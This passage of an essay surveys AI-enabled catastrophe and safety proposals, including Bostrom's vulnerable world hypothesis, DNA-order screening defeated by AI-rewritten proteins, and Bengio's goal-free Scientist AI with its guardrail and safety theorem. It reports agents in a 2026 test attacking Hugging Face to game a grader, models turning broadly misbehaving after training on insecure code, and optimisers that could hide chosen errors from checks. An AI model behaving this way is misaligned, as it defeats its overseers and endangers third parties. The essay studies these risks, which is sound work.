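The difference between the two approaches grows with the number of uses. Suppose that each use of a design tool carries a one in 100,000 chance that the user misses a vital question and causes a disaster. Over a million independent uses, the expected number of disasters is ten, and the chance of avoiding them all is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about one in 22,000. If the designers can remove the flaw instead, they have to succeed only once. Even if they had a one in ten chance of failing, there would be a 90% chance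 that no user ever met the problem.

The other 10% matters too, because a flaw that the designers miss is present in every copy, like the fault in CrowdStrike's file. Uses of a tool are also not really independent, because one user can warn everyone else about a danger or publish a mistake that reaches them.

A commenter replied that repeated use doesn't make disaster inevitable. Accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and they might keep falling towards zero. Suppose people use a tool a million times a year, and the chance of disaster per use is one in ten million in the first year and halves every year. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which adds up to 0.2, so the chance of ever having one is about 18%. But if the number of uses also doubles every year, the expected number of disasters stays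 at 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in 50 years is over 99%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether people learn about a product's dangers faster than its use grows. With ordinary products they often do, because they can study many small accidents. The garage generator causes no accidents until someone builds a bomb, and by then the plans are widely available.

### Misuse or misalignment?

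Another commenter objected that this story is about a dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, not about misaligned AI. Even if researchers solved alignment, people could still end the world by misusing what AI gives them. The commenter proposed keeping the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most capable models private, restricting what users can do with the models, and eventually making models resistant to retraining for weapons work.

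The objection is wrong about the person who asked for the generator, who wanted clean power and presumably did not want to publish plans for a weapon. Strong alignment covers everything a system can affect, so a strongly aligned tool would have mentioned the danger unasked. The objection is right about the person who builds the bomb, because a tool that did whatever its user wanted would help with the bomb too. To refuse, the tool would have to give more weight to the wishes of the people the bomb might kill.

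One proposal in the comments was that a system should help only if it believes the user wants the result and understands its consequences. Here, it would keep discussing the generator until the user understood and accepted the consequences for society. A more ambitious system might work out that the user would not want the generator given those consequences. The commenter who suggested this was wary of it, because such a system might pursue a slightly wrong version of the user's values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user. A tool that gives a warning and leaves the decision to the user has less opportunity to do any of this, although the user may ignore the warning.

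### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If the main danger is that a cheap weapon exists, AI is only one way people might find it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

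Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where some glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. Szilard would have wanted to stop other physicists from publishing related work, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the students would try to guess why, and some would guess correctly. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

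Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

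The danger from those few people depends on how hard the weapon is to make. Suppose one person in ten million would use it. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 people. If only one person in a thousand has the skill and equipment to make the weapon, and the 800 are no more likely than anyone else to have both, the expected number who could make it is 0.8. If the weapon needed only ordinary equipment, an AI tool that supplied the skill would raise that number to 800.

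Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The image of the urn makes disaster seem more certain than his argument does. If people keep drawing from the urn, they must eventually draw every ball. But Bostrom also says that a vulnerability can close again when protection against it becomes affordable, so it matters whether the weapon or the protection arrives first.

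His general solution is much stronger policing and global governance, which for some kinds of black ball would include constant surveillance of the whole world. He recognises that there are reasonable objections to this. He also suggests narrower measures for particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a machine for making it.

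### Dangerous truths next to useful ones

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies Bostrom's idea to artificial superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that whether people control such a system matters less than how much destructive power it makes available. Deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that is very good at finding useful truths will also find dangerous ones, even if it is honest and does what its developers want.

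Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect this to last, because armies and open-source developers will disagree with AI companies about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a biological weapon. Nielsen adds that developers can test how well a system understands the world by checking its predictions, whereas aligning it requires people to agree on its limits, and people keep changing their minds.

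His most controversial claim is that alignment research may increase the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success drew enormous investment into the race for more capable AI. He would prefer more people to work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies.

Two months later, Nielsen added a postscript criticising his own essay. Some readers had thought he opposed aligning AI at all. He answered that control over a superintelligence may well be useful but is not the same as safety from it, just as a swimmer may need stronger arms but will not reach the Olympics by training nothing else. He also considered a more hopeful comparison. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved enough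 to prevent it. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will keep up again.

Nielsen argues convincingly that alignment is not enough, but less convincingly that it matters little. As long as only a few organisations have a system that can design the weapon, most of the 800 people can't get the design if those systems all refuse to produce it. This protection ends when someone can get an equally capable system that doesn't refuse. Alignment and limits on access therefore depend on each other, because refusals do little if anyone can retrain the model, and restricting access doesn't help if approved users publish a dangerous design by mistake.

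Limits on materials would still work after both of these had failed. Another commenter on Wentworth's scenario pointed out that someone who wants a bomb needs more than a design, since they also have to obtain the materials and hide what they are doing. These obstacles are why real nuclear weapons have not spread as easily as knowledge about them. The garage generator is so frightening because Wentworth assumes these obstacles are absent.

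### Is a powerful plan dangerous whoever computes it?

Nielsen and Bostrom worry about people who want to cause harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger argue that a sufficiently powerful plan would be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger considers a plan chosen at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some extraordinarily ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would almost certainly kill everyone. Plans for such difficult goals are more likely to succeed if they include gathering as many resources as possible and removing anything that might interfere. People need many of the same resources and might interfere. On this view, the danger comes from the task, regardless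 of whether an agent wrote the plan or wants anything.

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a version of this in late 2021. One proposal was to build a system that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this was no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, and that a system with weaker plans would be about as useful as a rock. He gave the example of an AI that designs microscopic machinery and produces megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. No person could check what all of them would do.

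Shah agreed that powerful plans require reasoning about consequences, and that this is frightening. But he thought a system that only states its plans would have to be more intelligent to cause extinction, because its plan would have to be so complicated that the people carrying it out did not realise where it led. He thought it reasonably likely that this restriction and similar measures would be enough until AI could help end the danger.

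*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a paraphrased conversation in which Wentworth describes asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. He says that most possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people. Reading 100 plans and choosing a nice one would not help much, because the good ones are so rare. The best counter-argument came in a reply from Richard Ngo, who had debated the same issue with Yudkowsky.

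Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument has the same form, but its conclusion is false, since chess programs search through enormous numbers of moves without trying to gain power over anyone. He guessed that the argument also fails for proving a famous mathematical conjecture. Some commenters answered that curing cancer is different because it is harder than chess and involves more interaction with the real world. Ngo accepted that this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty, and not at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Evolution shaped people to pursue goals in the world much more than to do science, so he thought an AI might surpass them at a good deal of science while being much less of an agent.

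It also matters how the AI arrived at its answer. If it searched through many plans and kept the ones most likely to succeed, the result will probably contain whatever helps a plan succeed, including steps that nobody asked for. If it retrieved a document from a library, the result contains what the author wrote. That could still be instructions for a bomb, but the document was not selected for gathering resources or getting rid of opponents. A language model that predicts what a person would write is somewhere in between. Bensinger expects that a model able to produce a brain emulation by prediction would contain a powerful search of its own. This is a claim about what training produces, and the thought experiment with random plans does not support it.

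However, prediction can be dangerous even without search. A commenter on the generator scenario imagined that 99% of the people who invent such a generator realise it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% miss the danger and publish an article. A model trained to predict articles would imitate only the inventors who missed the danger, so it would produce the design without a warning.

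The garage generator doesn't fit Bensinger's argument very well. The design describes a machine and includes no instructions to gather resources or remove threats. It is dangerous because of the machine's physics. Searching for the cheapest design would add to the danger only if cheaper designs tended to be easier to turn into bombs.

Ngo's argument is therefore persuasive when a program scores designs on narrow properties, such as cost and power output, but less so when it scores plans on how much they change the world. Yudkowsky's objection to stated plans is strongest when nobody can check them, but many useful answers are much easier to check than instructions for trillions of atoms.

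### Forty thousand toxic molecules

A real experiment in 2022 resembled Wentworth's scenario in some ways. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed possible drugs and avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they set it to search for toxic molecules instead. It produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours.

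The researchers had spent years using computers to design drugs, and they wrote that this possibility had never occurred to them before the conference invitation. This supports Wentworth's claim that even expert users may not ask the right question. The software itself had little to do with the danger, because it searched for whatever its users told it to score highly and had no understanding of people that could have led it to refuse.

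The 40,000 molecules were only predictions, and the researchers did not make any of them. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and many of the molecules might be very hard to produce. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still need a laboratory, the ingredients and the skill to handle them. Controls on these would work whether a toxic molecule came from an AI tool or an old textbook, provided they covered the right ingredients.

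### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI tools can now rewrite a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function, so the new sequence of a dangerous protein may not resemble the known one.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software against such rewritten proteins, and thousands of the variants got through. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the study's senior author, writes on his page *The Paraphrase Project* that the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches. After the patches, the software flagged an average of about 97% of the variants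 that seemed most likely to work. The team was right to fix the software before publishing the study, because nobody could have withdrawn the findings afterwards.

The study was done entirely on computers, so it does not show how many of the variants would work as real proteins. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since examined this in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins as stand-ins.

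Missing 3% of variants is a small risk if dangerous orders are rare accidents, but a larger one if somebody keeps trying. If each variant has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 95%. But about 97 of the 100 would be flagged, so a company that investigates suspicious customers, instead of only rejecting their orders, would have plenty of warning.

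In a companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the same team calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point". Like the single opening in a nuclear weapon's metal enclosure, it is a place where a barrier works regardless of what the AI tool was trying to do or what the customer intends. The bomb's designers had an easier job because they knew exactly which signal to let through. Screening software has to recognise what is dangerous, which it mostly does by looking for resemblance to known proteins. One expert who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre considered it a significant challenge to predict which newly created proteins might be dangerous, including those created by accident. A useful biological design with a danger nobody had seen before, the equivalent of the garage generator, might pass every check.

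Some laboratories can also make DNA or proteins with their own equipment, without going through a company that screens orders. James Diggans, a co-author of the study, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that equipment makers should therefore screen their customers too, so that there are several layers of control. He cited a 2023 US executive order that encouraged this.

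The legal basis for these layers is weak. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. In May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the government's screening framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, screening in the United States was still largely voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union, but such proposals usually take more than a year to pass. Where screening is voluntary, a company that skips it saves money and can charge less, and someone with a dangerous order needs to find only one such company.

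## An AI predictor built to have no goals

Screening DNA orders limits what people can do with a dangerous design, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to change the AI itself. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would estimate what is true and forecast the results of actions but have no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made a formal case for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea.

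The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor. It would forecast people's plans and deceptions without steering towards them, just as a weather model forecasts storms. So far the Predictor is only a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for one and reports no experiments. In their September article *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) still write of "design requirements", and no full-scale Scientist AI appears to exist.

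### How goals could arise unasked

Companies usually train a language model in two stages, and Bengio and colleagues think goals could enter at either. In the first stage, the model learns to predict human writing. People write to persuade, deceive and protect themselves, so a model that continues their texts well has to imitate this behaviour, and it may keep doing so when it answers questions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to please the people who rate its answers, and flattery may work as well as the truth.

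An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Dung and Mai describe, supports the first explanation. Models with standard safety training behaved badly in many areas after further training on only insecure code. Another team traced the change to patterns inside the network that correspond to "evil" characters, which the models had learned from human text and nobody had asked them to play. But a model that plays a villain during a conversation doesn't necessarily have a goal that outlasts the conversation, so this is better evidence that models can develop behaviour nobody asked for than that they can develop such goals.

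AI agents behaved in a more goal-directed way during an OpenAI test in 2026. According to Lu and Bengio, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, but the agents found a way to calculate the codes without breaking in. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked and make their answers look legitimate. The attack was pointless because the grader checked only the code.

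This fits the second explanation, since the agents went to great lengths to satisfy a grader. But nobody designed the test to compare the explanations, and loose instructions may also have contributed to the agents' behaviour. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain behaviour that doesn't help with the task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

### From a claim to a probability

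Lu and Bengio illustrate the design with a software patch. Suppose a hospital asks whether installing a patch will make its patient records unavailable. The figures below are hypothetical.

The training data might include the vendor's announcement that the patch is safe. An ordinary language model would train on that sentence as it stands. For Scientist AI, a program first rewrites it to say that the vendor made this statement on a certain date, which is true even if the patch is faulty. Even a greeting like "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts, and a log from a test server would qualify.

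The rewriting is meant to let the Predictor learn that people make claims and express goals, without training it to repeat the claims or continue in the same voice. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but do not give a finished method.

Training then moves the Predictor towards the "Bayesian posterior". This is the probability a statement deserves once one has combined how likely it was beforehand with how well it explains the evidence. Suppose that 90% of the vendor's patches are safe, and that the vendor announces as safe 99% of its safe patches and 80% of its faulty ones. After the announcement, the probability that this patch is safe is

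(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 92%

The vendor's announcement barely changes the estimate, because the vendor announces almost the same thing when a patch is faulty. A model that only imitated the vendor would output that the patch is safe.

The true posterior covers an enormous number of statements, and nobody can calculate it exactly. Training reduces a score, or "loss", that reaches zero only when every prediction matches the posterior. A second network, the Explainer, produces statements that might help answer a question, such as "the patch is faulty". If the patch has an 8% chance of being faulty, and a faulty patch has a 60% chance of causing an outage while a safe one has a 1% chance, the overall probability of an outage is 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 6%. If the Predictor's immediate answer were 3%, training would penalise the inconsistency.

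In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models already have this kind of consistency. In one type of question, he showed a model a source's track record and asked how likely a new claim was to be true. In separate conversations, he asked how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful or if it was careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answers differed from the probability calculated from their separate answers by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave contradictory answers on some questions even when he reworded them.

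In every model, larger contradictions tended to go with larger errors, so a contradiction is a useful warning even if nobody knows the right answer. But consistent answers can still be wrong. On the scale Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. Consistency is also no evidence that a system lacks goals, since a system with goals can be consistent too.

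### No reward for consequences

Suppose the hospital installs the patch, nothing goes wrong and the staff are pleased. An AI company could ordinarily use that result to reward the model, but Bengio and colleagues forbid this. No training signal may depend on the actual or expected effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions of the network by checking which did better in use. They can add the outcome to the data for a later training run, but only as one more observation for the Predictor to explain.

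This is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. The Predictor would gain nothing in training from persuading the hospital to do something that made its forecast come true. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns rewards that depend on outcomes, so it does not apply to such a system.

Bengio and colleagues call the training "consequence-invariant" and define the term mathematically. If different futures that are equally likely given the past are swapped, the training should treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

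A simple example shows what would follow if the Predictor itself had this symmetry. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. If up and down are mirror images, the Predictor cannot steer the number to +10 from every starting point, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −10. But it can steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some goals. The design requires symmetry only in the training, not in the trained Predictor, because an imperfect Predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

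### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, it checks whether releasing it would be dangerous. People first define a harmful event, *H*, such as the hospital losing patient records for more than a day. A program then queries the Predictor for how likely *H* is if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't.

The program compares the two in log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. Suppose *H* has a probability of 0.1% if the program withholds the answer and 0.5% if it releases it, because the staff would then install the patch. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 1.6. If the threshold *α* is 0.5, the rise exceeds it, so the program withholds the answer and the staff have to decide without it.

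An automatic check like this would help with Wentworth's garage generator, whose user never thought to ask about bombs. As with any standard question, the designers would still have to name the harm beforehand. They can do so in ordinary language, and the Predictor should allow for several readings if the wording is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing *H* is very difficult, but think an imperfect choice will do because *H* does not affect what the Predictor learns to aim at. This is reasonable for the Predictor alone, but an agent that had to get its plans past the guardrail might search for ones that exploit gaps in the definition of *H*.

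The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. In a missile warning centre, silence during a real attack could be as dangerous as a false alarm. This is another example of the "always/never" conflict. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of *H* by 0.01, the guardrail would release them all, but the total rise could be 10. That would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. A second limit, *A*_safe, therefore applies to the total increase. For each use, the designers have to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total below *A*_safe.

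The calculation also has a problem with very rare disasters, because it keeps the log-odds finite by treating every probability below some small value *ε* as equal to *ε*. If *ε* were one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in two million would not affect the result. That omission hardly matters for a hospital outage but would be serious for a nuclear war.

### The theorem

Training starts from a network with random settings and adjusts them step by step, so chance partly determines which Predictor results. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, compared with never answering. Their main theorem limits the probability *ν*ₜ that training has produced a dangerous Predictor after *t* steps:

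*ν*ₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Both terms rely on sorting Predictors into "loss bands", so that all the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Among the random networks from which training starts, some fraction in each band is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest of these fractions. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If *R*_shell is one in a trillion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

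The proof is short. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction of a band is at most *C*_bad times its original value, which is at most *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it cannot exceed *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if both numbers are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be small because serious harm usually needs many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer the calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

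They expect *C*_bad to be small because nothing in training favours harmful Predictors. Training can make them more common only if a feature that lowers the loss happens to correlate with dangerous errors.

These arguments are not proofs. The theorem assumes the limit on *C*_bad, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that *R*_shell is small for any specific danger. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so generating networks and counting the dangerous ones cannot provide an estimate of *R*_shell for accurate Predictors. *R*_shell could also be much larger than expected if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

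A simpler result does not need the assumption about *C*_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, and the system would be safe if the posterior behind the guardrail is safe. But the safety of that posterior is also an assumption, and no real Predictor will have unlimited computing power.

### When one error is enough

The chatbot calculation gives such a tiny number because the harm requires thousands of errors. If errors are independent and each has a probability of 1%, even a disaster that requires only five of them happens just once in ten billion times, compared with once in a hundred for a disaster that requires one.

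The theorem still holds in the second case, but it gives little protection. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make the fatal error, *R*_shell is at least 1%. *C*_bad cannot be less than one, because the limit must also hold before training begins, so the theorem allows a chance of disaster of at least 1%.

A Predictor that interprets satellite data in a missile warning centre might have no goals and still mistake sunlight on clouds for an attack, as the Soviet system did in 1983. If a president had three minutes to act on its answer, the absence of any intent to deceive would make little difference. A lack of goals is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe when one wrong answer can trigger a large, fast effect.

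Bengio and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their separate argument that confident errors become rare as training continues is more relevant to the warning centre, but it assumes enough computing power and gives no error rate for any particular Predictor. They also accept that a finished Predictor may be overconfident about some unusual questions, as in Wentworth's long tail.

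Some mistakes would not count as dangerous under this definition, because it measures harm by the posterior's estimate rather than by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign that an AI-designed food preservative slowly damages the kidneys, even the perfect posterior will give the damage a low probability, and a Predictor that recommends the preservative would count as safe.

The guardrail may miss the same danger, because its harm estimate comes from the Predictor that produced the answer. If the Predictor underestimates the chance that the hospital's patch is faulty, it will also underestimate the chance of an outage and, probably, the harm of releasing that answer. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that made CrowdStrike's file checker fail.

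Several answers can also be wrong together without any hidden plan, if they all depend on the same fact and it is missing from the data. Bengio and colleagues would reply that a good Predictor should recognise the gap and give a less certain answer, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This helps if the data show that something is missing, but not if nobody has any reason to suspect the danger.

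A check that does not depend on the Predictor would help more. Lu and Bengio recommend combining the Predictor with ordinary software controls, independent verification and human approval for important actions. The hospital staff could first install the patch on one spare computer, which would reveal many faults regardless of what the Predictor had forecast.

The theorem also does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, such as by asking which of several attacks would do the most damage. The guardrail might block the answer, but only if *H* covers that damage and the Predictor detects the risk. The theorem does not cover agents that use the Predictor to choose their actions either. If a program queries the Predictor about a thousand plans and carries out the one most likely to succeed, the whole system is optimising even though the Predictor is not.

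### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

Training might also create an optimiser that nobody intended, as Hubinger and colleagues warned. To predict difficult events well, a network may need to search through possibilities, and that search could come to serve a goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser would get no reward for pursuing a goal in the outside world. To cause the harm they consider, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many safety questions. This would raise its loss, and such Predictors should be rare in any band. If it did not distort its answers, its plans should appear in the Explainer's statements, where people can read them.

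The reply is persuasive when harm requires many false answers, but it is again weakest when a single error is enough. A capable optimiser would choose its errors, just as a system that searches for inputs can find ones that defeat barriers that would stop random inputs. If the loss is an average over a billion questions, one false answer hardly affects it. The design requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions as a group, but one question may still be a tiny part of that group.

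A related problem is that a network may contain information missing from its answers. For example, it might detect signs of a plot in the data and still give an innocent explanation. Researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer should help, because it puts the reasons for an answer into words and the Predictor has to assign each reason a probability. A false but plausible explanation should then conflict with other predictions and raise the loss.

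Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because some information inside the network may be impossible to put into words. They argue that the theorem does not need a full one, since hidden knowledge causes harm only if it produces dangerous answers. Their argument therefore still depends on *R*_shell and *C*_bad, which nobody has measured.

### Predictions that change what they predict

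A forecast can affect the event it describes even if the Predictor has no goals. Suppose depositors ask the Predictor whether their bank will fail. If the published forecast is below 10%, they stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. A forecast of 2% would therefore be accurate once depositors had read it, and so would a forecast of 90%.

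Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating the release of a forecast as an action with consequences. A forecast *q* of an event *y*, given the circumstances *x*, is consistent if it is still the Predictor's estimate after allowing for its own publication:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*))

Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and *Q̃* is the published forecast. The term "do" means that someone sets the published value deliberately, so the Predictor estimates what that value would cause and does not use it as evidence about the past. If several forecasts are consistent, the surrounding program, or "scaffold", chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. It might choose the one with the least predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast is consistent, for example when drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50%. The scaffold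 then publishes a forecast that is as close to consistent as possible.

Releasing 2% is clearly better for the depositors. But the scaffold has chosen an outcome as well as an accurate number, and a program that compares outputs by their effects is a small optimiser. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the aim is written in readable code rather than hidden in a network. Their approach still depends on the Predictor correctly predicting how people will react. If it wrongly predicted that depositors would stay calm after a forecast of 20%, publishing that number could start a run on the bank before anyone corrected it.

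### Competing with ordinary AI

A safe Predictor reduces risk only if people use it in place of more dangerous systems. Dung and Mai expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI, since private companies fear falling behind. They also doubt that removing goals would be enough to make extremely capable systems safe. Goals might emerge anyway, and a superintelligent chatbot without goals might still manipulate its users into giving it access to more tools.

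Bengio and colleagues argue that their design need not reduce capability. Rewriting the training text adds information about who said what without removing any. In principle, the Predictor could use the same kind of network and the same data and computing power as a language model, and still predict the next word of a text. They have not tested this. Their safety argument also requires training a Predictor from scratch, so converting a company's existing model would not be enough. They think experiments with a converted model could still provide early evidence.

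Better accuracy might persuade companies to pay for this, but Potash's results suggest that the advantage could be small, because the best ordinary models already make fairly consistent probability judgements without special training. Comparing these models with a capable Predictor on the same difficult questions would be more informative, but nobody has built one yet.

Companies could also keep their agents and use a Predictor to check them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. It adds that if the Scientist AI is as capable as the agent, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent.

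The first half of this criticism is serious when someone is trying to get past the check, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately deceptive prompts from their theorem. The second half is less convincing, because a Predictor only supplies probabilities. Companies have strong economic reasons to want software that carries out tasks, and for that they still need something that acts. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold act, with the Predictor checking its actions before it takes them.

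## Separating the part that plans from the part that acts fast

One way to divide up the work is to have an AI that only checks another system's actions. The commenter under *Alignment as Translation* wanted a different division, with fast systems kept separate from unpredictable ones and people checking the instructions that pass between them.

### The layered proposal

The commenter took the idea from large businesses and armies. The top level of an army decides on a strategy, the middle levels turn it into plans, and the lowest level follows orders. The top level can change the orders, but it cannot interrupt each action and usually hears about actions afterwards. An AI version might have a slow, inventive system that writes a trading strategy and a simple, fast program that carries it out.

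This design partly answers Wentworth's objection that human checks slow a system down, because people check only the messages from the slow system to the fast one. These messages are infrequent, so reading them would not delay any single trade, but people must be able to understand them.

Wentworth replied that a system can obey its rules and still surprise people, because the rules may not mean what people intended. The program that runs Python code always follows Python's rules, yet programmers are constantly surprised by what their code does. If the rules are in ordinary language, something has to turn them into steps for a machine, which is the translation problem again. The commenter answered that Python's surprises have not ended the world, because the program running the code is not intelligent. Wentworth thought intelligence made no difference if a system's effects were large, fast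 and irreversible.

The Knight Capital case supports Wentworth's point, since the router followed its rules exactly while it lost $460 million. But people can study a written rule for years before anything depends on it, which they can't do with a decision made in the moment. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good place to find out how much they can learn that way.

### Computing the advice in advance

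Every large airliner carries a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS, uses hand-written rules. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS advised climbing, while the other crew descended on TCAS's advice. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew in time. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but changing TCAS is slow. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years.

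Its successor, ACAS X, does most of its planning on the ground. A computer scores the possible advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", for millions of situations and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the scores for that situation. It sometimes adjusts them for factors such as nearness to the ground, then gives the pilots the advisory with the best score. The system still searches in flight, but over fewer than 20 options whose scores come mostly from the table.

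Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the computer fills the table. It starts at the moment when the two aircraft might collide and works backwards, one step at a time. The expected cost of giving advisory *a* in situation *s*, with *k* steps left, is

*J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × min *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*, *a′*)

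*C* is the immediate cost, such as the cost of disturbing the pilots. *T* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the sum covers every possible *s′*. The last term is the cost of the best advisory *a′* in *s′*, a value the computer has already worked out.

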